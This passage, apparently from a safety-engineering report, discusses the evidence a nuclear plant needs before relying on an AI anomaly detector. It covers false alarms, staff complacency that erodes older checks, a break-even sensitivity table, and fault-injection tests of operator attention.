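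Existing safeguards offer less protection against false alarms than against misses. Adelard warns that spurious trips may cancel a detector's benefit, and if the detector can shut down the reactor, this warning applies even when every miss is harmless. The permissive rule needs an upper limit on the number of false alarms and on the harm each can do. Operators can usually estimate the number from a few months of normal data, and can limit the harm by having a person check each alarm before anything else happens.

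Reliance is harder to limit, because a safeguard can remain in the written procedures while staff pay less attention to it. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that people may stop monitoring an AI that usually works well, and so no longer be an effective backup. ONR wants safety cases to consider how dependence on AI could affect staff skills and awareness in the long term.

How much evidence the example plant needs depends heavily on what happens to its older checks. The table below gives the break-even sensitivity in three situations, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. It also shows how many anomalies the detector would have to catch without a miss for the lower end of the usual 95% interval to reach that sensitivity.

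| What happens to the older checks | Harm per miss | Break-even sensitivity | Anomalies caught in a row | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff keep them all up | 10 | 55% | 7 | 3.5 years |
| Staff rely on the detector and react later | 14 | 70% | 11 | 5.5 years |
| The plant ends its operators' rounds | 60 | 94% | 58 | 29 years |

The permissive rule is reasonable in the first situation, but plants may not stay in that situation. ONR allows operators to start with stricter controls and relax them later if they show that the controls are unnecessary. After four years in which the detector caught all eight anomalies, managers at the example plant might propose ending the rounds. Eight detections would be enough to justify keeping the detector alongside the rounds, but far too few to justify ending them.

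The plant would therefore need a new safety case before removing any safeguard. It would also need to check that staff still use the remaining ones. Managers could insert recorded faults into the control room displays, but not into the detector's data, and measure how quickly staff notice them. If staff took longer than before the plant installed the detector, the plant would have moved towards the second row of the table even though no procedure had changed.
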